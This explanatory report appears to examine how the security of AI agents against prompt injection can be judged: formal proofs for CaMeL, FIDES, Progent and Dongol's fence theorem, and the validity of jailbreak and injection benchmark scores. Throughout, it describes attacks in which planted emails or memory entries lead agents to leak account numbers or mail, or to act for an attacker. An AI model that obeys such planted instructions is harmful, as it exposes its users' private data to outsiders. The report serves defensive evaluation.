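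The zero is also less impressive because the filter and the scoring program searched for nearly the same thing. The filter blocked exact matches, and the scorer counted exact matches as leaks. A response that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also used leak scores to choose which attacks to develop, so it had little to learn from when facing the filter. The result shows that the filter reliably blocked exact matches, but it gives no upper bound on leaks in other forms.

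A less prominent result complicates the claim that every defence relying on the model broke. With all the defences combined except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but the worst scored 0.10. The paper's scoring assigned 0.30 to each secret, so no secret leaked without the filter either, although this was a single run. The leaks can only have been the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions.

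Even a perfect result here wouldn't carry over to the email agent. The attacks were single messages from the user, with no tools or poisoned documents. The paper also doesn't report how often benign tasks succeeded, so a filter that blocked many ordinary replies would have looked just as good. Although an exact-match filter can protect a password, it can't determine whether a particular attachment should go to a particular client. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's product. That is a reason to want a replication, though the scoring flaws would matter whoever ran the test.

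### When there is nothing to compare

For many agents, buyers have no test results to weigh. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. They read documents and explored some demos but ran no safety tests.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
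| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |

The two counts for outside testing leave out four agents without explanation. One may be HubSpot's Breeze. An outside firm tested its security, but neither the method nor the results were published. The three agents with documented testing are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Some entries will be out of date by now.

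Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" for confirmed absence. People easily lose that distinction when repeating the numbers. For example, *Safety & Alignment*, an online survey of agent research, lists the second row of the table as "23/30 have no third-party safety testing". An agent in that row may have passed a demanding test under a confidentiality agreement, or it may never have been tested.

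A company's silence about its safety results may be a bad sign, since a company with excellent results has good reason to publish them. But companies keep results private for other reasons too, and the Index found that sellers of business software tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, so they may never have produced a comparable number. The incident records don't favour the more open companies either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet it is also among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. That probably reflects how closely people watch it, which is another reason not to infer an agent's safety from the public record.

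A safety comparison needs results for both agents. If agent A leaks mail in 1% of attacks and nobody has published a figure for agent B, B could be better or worse, however carefully A is documented. A firm choosing between them can ask B's vendor for results or test both agents in the configuration it will use. It can also reasonably refuse to buy from a vendor that won't answer, but the lack of an answer doesn't show that B is more dangerous.

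## What can a formal specification or proof establish?

The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but another attack might still have worked. A proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which makes it the most attractive evidence a vendor can offer. It is also easy to read too much into a proof, because it applies to a mathematical description of an agent, and the program a buyer runs may differ from that description.

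### From a wish to running code

Suppose the office manager's firm wants to be sure that no stranger's email can make the agent reveal the firm's bank details. To guarantee this for the installed agent, the firm needs four things: a formal specification of the requirement; a mathematical description of the agent, including what the language model might do and what an attacker can see; a proof that the agent, as described, meets the specification; and a program that behaves as described.

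A specification can allow the harm it was meant to prevent. For example, a rule that the agent never sends out bank details would forbid ordinary invoices, so the firm has to allow exceptions, and any exception may permit a disclosure the firm wanted to stop.

A formal description of an agent can leave out something that matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a reported attack in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that later conversations leaked the user's messages. Anyone who had described the agent as starting each conversation with no memory of earlier ones could have "proved" it safe from this attack.

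The theorem can be wrong, although checking every step of its proof with a program called a proof assistant makes that much less likely. It can also be true for an uninteresting reason. For example, one of Dongol's definitions covers only runs that finish. An agent that loops forever has no such runs, so it satisfies the definition however badly it behaves. Dongol therefore judges such agents by a separate definition for endless runs.

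Finally, the program can differ from its description. This happened with CaMeL, one of three well-known systems that check an agent's tool calls from outside the model.

### How CaMeL, FIDES and Progent work

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the manager's request and writes a short program to find the supplier's email, extract the delivery time, look up the calendar and send a reply. A quarantined model reads the email and returns values such as "Thursday", but it has no tools. A trusted interpreter runs the program and attaches a "capability" to every value, which records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the call, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the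 call. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an instruction planted in the email can change the value of a variable, but it can't reach the model that writes the program.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES, which labels all data for trust and confidentiality. Data derived from several sources inherits the restrictions of each. For example, a summary of two documents is untrusted if either document is, and only people allowed to read both documents may read the summary. Before the agent makes a consequential tool call, FIDES can check that the decision to make the call rested only on trusted data. It can also check that every recipient is allowed to read information before the agent sends it.

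Under these rules, an agent that read the supplier's email in the usual way, by putting it in the model's context, could no longer reply, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables. The planning model can pass these variables to a tool without reading them, and it can also ask a quarantined model for a limited answer, such as yes or no. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this separation of two models, known as the Dual LLM pattern, in both CaMeL and FIDES.

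*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't track data. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task unfolds. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then determines whether the new rules would permit anything that the old ones didn't. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions, but someone has to approve any that widen them. For example, if a malicious email leads the model to propose a rule that lets the agent write to the attacker, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion.

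All three teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. Shi and colleagues also used the ASB suite. The CaMeL figures below are the ones Narisetty and colleagues report.

| System | What its developers proved | What they only tested |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No theorem that the interpreter enforces its policies | No successful attacks within its threat model on AgentDojo; 77% of tasks solved under attack, against 84% without the defence |
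| FIDES | A precise property and an argument that label tracking can enforce it, but no full proof for the FIDES planner | No real successes on AgentDojo with policies on, against 152 for a basic agent without them |
| Progent | The agent's permissions can't widen without approval | Attack success of 1.0% on AgentDojo (39.9% without Progent) and 3.9% on ASB (70.3% without it) |

FIDES is designed to provide explicit secrecy. Any sequence of steps the agent might carry out defines a function g that turns the data before it into the data after it. If two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also agree on everything public, so no confidential value has flowed directly into a public place.

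Explicit secrecy does not cover information revealed by which actions the agent chooses and in what order. If the agent writes to a supplier only when the firm's account is overdrawn, the supplier can infer the overdraft from receiving a message, regardless of its content. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because, they argue, closing it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential. They also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and they leave out timing.

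Progent's theorem is about permissions, so it holds even if the initial rules are too generous. It would also hold under Progent's setting that automatically approves every expansion of permissions, but it would then provide no protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers.

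In the FIDES tests, attacks had no real success against the basic agent either once it had the same kind of policy checks, so the checks stopped the attacks. The FIDES design mostly added the ability to complete tasks under those checks. With GPT-4o, it completed 59.0% of office tasks, compared with 37.0% for the basic agent, but only 41.0% of travel tasks, compared with 73.0%.

Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields where AgentDojo plants attacks. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the checks, but a firm labelling its own data has no list of where attacks will appear. Narisetty and colleagues say that all such systems under-specify how trust labels are assigned. For example, most of them label whatever the user types as trusted, including text the user has pasted from a stranger.

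### Flaws in the interpreter

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined CaMeL's interpreter and found places where its tracking fails. One concerns branches that a program doesn't take. Suppose a variable starts with the public value "yes", and the program changes it to "no" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so the interpreter leaves its label public, although its value now reveals that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s.

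Another flaw lies outside the interpreter, in the ordinary, untracked loop that CaMeL uses to retry failed attempts. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal a little about the secret, and many retries can reveal it piece by piece. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string made it trusted.

These flaws can remain even when a design has a security proof. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and shows that the extended design satisfies two formally defined security properties. The implementation builds on the same interpreter, so it still misses the untaken branches, and it avoids the retry problem only because it doesn't retry.

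Garby and colleagues prove theorems about the program that runs. They wrote an interpreter in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved a form of noninterference for every agent program it can run. Noninterference means that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Their version accounts for the randomness of language models but does not rule out leaks through whether a run finishes. The same verified interpreter calls the model, which nearly closes the gap between description and code. The network request to the model is still outside the verified part, and the tools in the experiments were simulations inside the program.

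They then tested an agent built this way on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make a payment according to its instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. The theorem still held because the agent's plan had explicitly marked the file's contents as trustworthy. The system allows this because some tasks are impossible without it. With one of the models tested, removing that option reduced completed tasks from 36 of 48 to 30.

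In the same experiment, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL in 588 completed runs with its policies on, although it has no comparable theorem. Two failures in 1,296 runs and none in 588 are too close to show which system is more secure. The systems differed widely in usefulness, since CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs with its policies on.

### Comparing an agent with a more obedient twin

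Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. The office manager's agent, for example, tells suppliers when the manager is free, which it learns from a private calendar. One remedy is to specify what the agent may release for each task. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model ignores any instructions planted in what it reads. The real agent counts as relatively secure if its only leaks are ones the reference agent also has. The idea comes from research on processors, where a similar comparison identifies leaks that appear only when a chip runs instructions ahead of time.

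A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same thing, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees a difference:

Act(run 1) = Act(run 2), but Obs(run 1) ≠ Obs(run 2)

Act stands for the attacker's inputs, such as the emails the agent reads, and Obs stands for what the attacker observes. If the attacker can tell apart two runs of the agent with different secrets, the attacker must also be able to tell apart two runs of the reference agent with the same two secrets. The attacker may use a different email for the reference agent.

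In Dongol's Leaky Summariser example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up the user's account number, read the email and show the user a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the URL, and the model follows it. If the account number is 1111 in one run and 2222 in another, the attacker's server receives two different requests. The reference agent reads the same email but fetches nothing, so the attacker can't tell its runs apart. Leaky Summariser isn't relatively secure, because it has a leak that its reference agent lacks.

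In Fenced Summariser, the monitor removes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor denies the request. The attacker's server receives nothing in either run, so there is no leak and the agent is relatively secure.

The definition allows an attacker to extract information they could have obtained through the task itself. In another example, a user has authorised an agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email says "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the agent obeys. The agent has broken its instructions, but it passes because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. The agent would fail if an injection made it add a password-reset code to its reply, because no email would make the reference agent send the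 code.

This tolerance can allow too much. Suppose the task lets anyone guess a secret number and learn whether the guess is right. The reference agent then reveals one yes-or-no answer per run. If an injected instruction makes the real agent send the whole number, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, some guess tells them apart. Dongol gives a stricter, "uniform" version of the definition that rules this out.

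### The fence theorem

Fenced Summariser is one small agent facing one attack. Dongol's fence theorem covers a whole class of agents, under these conditions:

- When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call.
- No later trusted input gives a revoked tool back.
- Each planted instruction leads to a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The contents of an injected call may include secrets, but when the model obeys can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
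- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages it receives, but not their timing. Dongol calls this the event level.
- The run is finite. For runs that may go on forever, the model must also not be able to obey planted instructions forever.

If all this holds, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is and whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. It also meets the stricter uniform definition. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it with no visible effect, so the reference agent matches that step by waiting. Every other step is the same in both.

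Isabelle, a proof assistant, checked this theorem and all of Dongol's others, about 31,600 lines in total. Dongol used Claude Code to help generate the theorems and proofs. Isabelle's check makes an error in the proofs unlikely, so a doubtful reader has more reason to examine the definitions and conditions.

Small departures from the conditions matter. If the plan decides when to revoke the sending tool, it must do so before the first untrusted read, because an injected call can run between reading the email and revoking the tool. If an agent handles one email after another, restoring the tool between emails is unsafe while the model can still see the previous one, but safe once a new session has cleared the model's context.

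The limit to single calls also matters because a planted instruction that can run a small program inside the agent can overwrite a variable that the plan will later send. The plan itself then sends the leaking message, so the fence doesn't stop it. A sandbox that discards the program's changes stops the leak, provided the monitor also blocks the program's calls and reads.

The fence can stop the office manager's agent from finishing its task, which was to read the supplier's email and then reply. A fence that covers the sending tool would block the reply, and one that leaves the tool available wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions if planted instructions could call it. Relative security doesn't measure the lost work, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same ability. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so benign task success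 has to be measured separately.

### One agent, two observers

Approval is an alternative to a fence for agents that have to write to outsiders after reading their mail. Dongol first considers an agent whose user approves use of the sending tool but not a particular message. An injected message can use up that approval before the planned message is sent, and it can carry private data. In Call Approval, the user approves the exact text, and each approval allows one message.

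To see what can still go wrong, suppose the manager approves a reply offering a supplier £4,000, and a private note records the most the firm would pay. The supplier has planted an instruction to send the figure in the note. If that figure is £5,000, the injected message doesn't match the approved one, so the monitor denies it and the planned reply goes out on schedule. If the figure is £4,000, the injected message matches and goes out one step early. This uses up the approval, so the monitor denies the planned reply.

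Either way, the supplier receives one message offering £4,000. An observer who sees only the contents and order of messages learns nothing more, and Dongol proves that Call Approval is relatively secure at this event level. The proof covers any planted instruction to send a message, as long as the model can't keep obeying it forever. But an observer who also sees when each step happens can notice that the reply came early and infer that £4,000 is the firm's limit. The reference agent always replies at the planned step, so Call Approval is not relatively secure at the step level.

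### What has to be true of the installation

The theorems apply to a real agent only if its installation meets seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change steps | The model itself picks the recipient of the planned email |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time | The agent also has a browser that bypasses the monitor |
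| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The scaffold puts new mail in the prompt before the monitor has ruled |
| Silent denials | A denied request has no effect the attacker can see | An error message or a public log shows the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
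| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A long-term memory carries an instruction over |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to the sources the plan trusts | The calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

A buyer can check most of these, and they are good questions to ask a vendor. Several are close to the requirements for a reference monitor.

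Dongol also excludes some harms and systems. Hijacking without a leak is out of scope, so an agent that deletes the manager's files on an attacker's orders could still count as relatively secure. The theorems don't cover systems of several agents or side channels such as the size of network packets. They don't cover probabilities either, so no failure rate follows from them. They also assume that the planner wrote a correct plan, and that no tool's reply depends on the request, which rules out a search engine under the attacker's control. Perhaps the most important exclusion is the ordinary agent in a loop, whose model chooses each call as it goes. It has no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

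### When do two proofs rank two systems?

Leaky Summariser and Fenced Summariser make an ideal comparison because both run the same plan and face the same attacker under the same assumptions. Dongol proves that Fenced Summariser meets the definition and Leaky Summariser doesn't, so the fenced agent is better on this property.

Two proofs without a disproof support a weaker conclusion. Suppose vendor A proves that its agent leaks nothing to an attacker who sees contents and timing, and vendor B proves the same for an attacker who sees only contents. A's proof also covers B's weaker attacker, so A has the stronger guarantee, and a buyer can fairly prefer A's evidence. But B's agent may resist the stronger attacker just as well, and perhaps nobody has tried to prove it. Each proof establishes only a minimum level of security, so the two proofs don't show that B's agent is less secure.

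A definition is also not always stronger when its observer sees more. Dongol's step-level observer sees more than the event-level one, but the step-level definition compares only runs of equal length. An agent whose secret changes the number of steps can therefore pass at the step level and fail at the event level. The two levels are guaranteed to agree only under a further condition, roughly that the pattern of reads and messages depends solely on the attacker's input.

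Proofs of different properties usually can't be used to rank the systems. Dongol applies several properties to the same small agents, including the calendar agent described above and one called Tagged Branch. Tagged Branch queries a quarantined model about an email and the user's private notes, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public, so a check on data labels allows either to be sent, but the choice between them can reveal what is in the notes.

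| Property | Calendar agent | Tagged Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Fails | Fails |
| Explicit secrecy | Fails | Passes |
| Relative security | Passes | Fails |

A vendor that has proved explicit secrecy and a vendor that has proved relative security could each name an agent that satisfies only the property they proved. This can't happen when one property implies the other. For example, an agent that satisfies noninterference has no leaks, so it is also relatively secure against the same observer.

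The assumptions also have to match. Two agents may both rely on a theorem that assumes denials are silent, but if one of them records its denials in a public log, the theorem no longer applies to that agent.

Even under a single definition, a system that fails isn't always more harmful than one that passes. Suppose a plan uses the sending tool to send a secret to an outsider by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret through the fetching tool. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the firm revokes the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret but the real agent still leaks it through the fetching tool, so the verdict changes to insecure. By the subset argument, the second configuration can do no more harm than the first, since it can take fewer actions. Relative security measures what injections add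 to a task, so a buyer who cares about total disclosure also needs a bound on what the plan itself discloses.

None of this ranks CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. Progent's theorem limits how permissions change, FIDES aims to limit direct flows of data, and CaMeL's developers offered no comparable theorem. Finding out which system fails least often requires running all three on the same tasks.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

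All these proofs concern tool calls, permissions and data flows, which programs can define exactly. Some researchers want to extend the method to physical harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should act only through a checking process with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model.

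Critics doubt that anyone can build the first two parts well enough. The argument is best known from a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and from *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson. Critics argue that the physical world is too complicated to model completely and that nobody knows how to write down everything that counts as harm. A standard example is DNA synthesis, where they say that predicting whether a new sequence would make a dangerous virus might require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule.

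The published reply is that a world model can be incomplete without being wrong. A model that can only predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees is still useful if the danger starts at 80. Similarly, a checker might not need to predict how sick a virus would make someone. It could reject every sequence that might encode a protein able to get the virus into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, so safety would again mean giving up some useful work. On this view, a specification can list states to avoid without capturing everything people value, and a runtime monitor can switch to a cautious backup system when reality doesn't match the model.

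The critics still doubt that such cautious models can be both correct and informative for problems that matter, since nothing can be proved from a model that allows for everything. Because manipulation is one of the dangers, they ask what a cautious model of human psychology would look like. They also object that supporters cite the risks of general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are needed, but turn to narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are possible.

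That complaint is partly right, because the reply limits the approach to areas with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and concedes that specifying safety for open-ended conversation looks intractable. An email agent works in natural language. One can prove that it won't write to strangers, but there is no agreed way to state mathematically that it won't send a supplier something harmful.

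Supporters also expected AI to make theorems much easier to prove, and Dongol's use of Claude Code is an example. Proofs can cover the running code too, as with Garby and colleagues' interpreter. But people must still decide which harms the specification should cover, and if two vendors decide differently, their proofs can't be compared.

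## When can the test scores of two systems be compared?

When proofs can't rank two agents, we can compare their failure rates on tests. But the rates can differ because the agents differ, because the tests differ, or because the scoring treats the agents differently, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a difference between attack success rates supports a claim about safety. It uses methods from statistics and from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that people define differently.

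### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the office manager's firm plants malicious instructions in 100 inboxes and runs two email agents on them. Agent A leaks mail in 40 and agent B in 65. "B leaked more often in this test" is a descriptive claim that follows directly from the counts. "B would leak more often in our mailboxes" is an inferential claim, because it extends the result to inboxes that weren't tested. "A is safer" is an evaluative claim, because it adds the judgement that leaking mail under attack is the right thing to measure.

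Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors who call the new treatment superior are making a claim about future patients, and they must also consider side effects and perhaps cost. If the trial had measured two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, doctors would reject the comparison, however many patients took part.

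A score's estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate. In the trial, it is the three-year survival rate among all the patients who might get the treatment. For the firm, it might be the chance that a poisoned email in an ordinary inbox makes the agent leak. Under the framework, two scores can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each score is a valid measurement of its estimand. Testing more inboxes reduces the effect of chance but does not help meet either condition.

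To state an estimand, testers have to specify what counts as a successful attack, which goals attackers pursue and how often, the conditions of the attack (such as what the attacker knows), and how to combine several attempts at the same goal. The actual test uses a judge as a proxy for the definition of success and a list of scenarios as a proxy for all the goals attackers might have. A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

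### One try against 392

Their main example comes from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Huang and colleagues compared their own method with an established one, GCG, on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Their method succeeded for 89% of harmful requests and GCG for 31%, and they concluded that theirs was more effective.

GCG refined an addition to each request over 500 steps, and then the model gave one response. Huang and colleagues' method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It generated 392 responses per request, eight for each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring program picked the most harmful response, and the judge ruled only on that one. So Huang and colleagues' 89% estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single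 response does.

That difference in counting can produce almost any gap. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a method with a 1% chance per try would score 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, over 392 independent tries. Huang and colleagues' method may be better, but these two figures aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the additions it produced along the way.

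They then ran their own experiment, drawing 49 responses per request at each of the 49 settings. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all the settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's responses more random.

This happened for the same reason that the ranking of the two invented systems reversed earlier. Over many attempts, a slight weakness everywhere matters more than a serious weakness in a few places. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance. The average chance hardly changed, but more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

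Elaborate attacks can also look better than they are if the baseline gets fewer tries. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but their baseline was asking only once. That baseline worked 31% of the time on the smaller Llama 2. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each plain request 50 times at a high level of randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

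Llama 2 is long out of date, so these rates are not a sound basis for judging a current model. But comparing one developer's single-attempt rate with another's rate over 100 attempts is the same counting error, whatever the models' age.

### Scenarios that don't measure harm

Two scores can have comparable estimands and still measure them badly. One cause is the choice of scenarios. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, and in some categories models complied with 80% to 94% of them when first asked. But one of the requests only asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous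 on this test, while a model that refused them all would look safe even though it was mostly being unhelpful.

Agent tests can have the same fault. If a scenario counts any email to an outside address as a leak, an agent that sends an invoice to the right customer fails.

### How a judge's mistakes become a safety gap

The other cause is the judge. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a successful attack, or it can count a failed attack as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. For single attempts, the score to expect is

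expected score = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term covers attacks that succeeded and that the judge noticed. The second covers attacks that failed but fooled the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to construct a case in which two equally vulnerable systems get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
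| True attack success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Successful attacks the judge catches (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Failed attacks the judge wrongly counts (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time for each of two systems, but its mistakes are mostly missing unsafe behavior by system A and flagging safe behavior by system B. A can then look clearly safer even if it isn't, and a larger test would only make people more confident in that result. A developer's statement that its judge "agrees with humans 80% of the time" therefore doesn't rule out this bias.

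If testers know the two error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives a true rate of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 for both A and B. To get the error rates, people have to check a sample of verdicts separately for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each system too, and found that jailbreak studies rarely do. They also warn that without detailed logs of the individual runs, testers often can't repair a comparison afterwards.

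Judges do sometimes make more errors on one system than on another. One group of researchers noticed that their judges repeatedly marked a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. According to a rule-based judge, the same group's attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

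When real failures are rare, a judge's false positives matter most. Suppose an agent never falls for an attack, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its runs. If those errors are independent, the agent will have a 14% chance of at least one reported failure in 15 attempts. A program that checks whether a message actually left the mailbox should make far fewer such errors than a model reading a transcript, so buyers should ask which kind of judge a test used.

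### The Gray Swan benchmark

The most prominent current comparison of agents from different developers is Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic adopted it after retiring an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models scored too close to perfect to be told apart. The new benchmark's July 2026 results include the rates within 15 attempts quoted earlier, 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna).

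The benchmark grew out of a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts worked. For the July benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer. The harms were leaks of private data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked against several models.

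In this comparison, every model faced attacks from the same pool, with the same numbers of attempts and with extended thinking on. The scores estimate roughly the chance that someone with 15 of these ready-made attacks gets at least one through. They are less informative about an attacker who studies one particular agent. When Anthropic let an automated attacker, trained on earlier models, make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of them.

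Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while rival models ran on their public endpoints, the services that developers pay to use, which may include safeguards. The figure for Opus 5 therefore measures the model alone, while Muse Spark's may also reflect protections its developer adds for customers. Schneier quoted the results without mentioning this difference. A buyer who reads the chart as a ranking of products is partly mistaken, although the difference probably puts Claude at a disadvantage.

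A test may also define a successful attack differently than a buyer would. In the original contest, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. Under that rule, an agent passes if it forwards the firm's mail to a stranger and then tells the user it did so. The rule makes sense for studying attacks that nobody notices, but the manager would count the forwarded mail as a leak whether or not the agent reported it. The rule also favours a model that tends to report what it did over one that doesn't.

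### Who ran it, and who published it

Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the contest paper. This makes it unlikely that anyone rigged the attacks to favour one company. But developers choose which results to put in their system cards, and their own tests can produce different results from the benchmark.

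In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, for example, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna is the most robust of the three on this test but by far the least robust on the Gray Swan benchmark. The success rates aren't comparable across the two tests, because the first averages over attacks and Gray Swan allows 15 attempts, but that difference alone shouldn't reverse the ranking unless the models' weaknesses are spread very differently.

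A possible explanation is that the two tests use different attackers. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trains its models against GPT-Red. When a model is tested with an attacker it trained against, its score may mostly reflect how well it learned that attacker's habits. The differences on OpenAI's test are also under one percentage point, so they may not mean much. The outside benchmark looks like the better guide for choosing between Sol and Luna.

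### The same model with two scores

By September 2026 the benchmark had 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks, and both companies published new results. The table gives success rates within 15 attempts:

| System | July, Anthropic | September, Anthropic | September, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | – |
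| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

Opus 5's measured hijacking rate rose over the summer, from 2.0% in July to 4.8%, because the test changed. The later test used a different set of attacks, and Anthropic now required outside testers to leave on the classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% should therefore be compared with the 4.8%, which gives a reduction of almost four fifths. Comparing it with the July figure would suggest a reduction of only half.

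Identical figures from different columns can measure different things. In the original contest, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the worst result of the 13 models. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts with a different set of attacks, which is a much better result.

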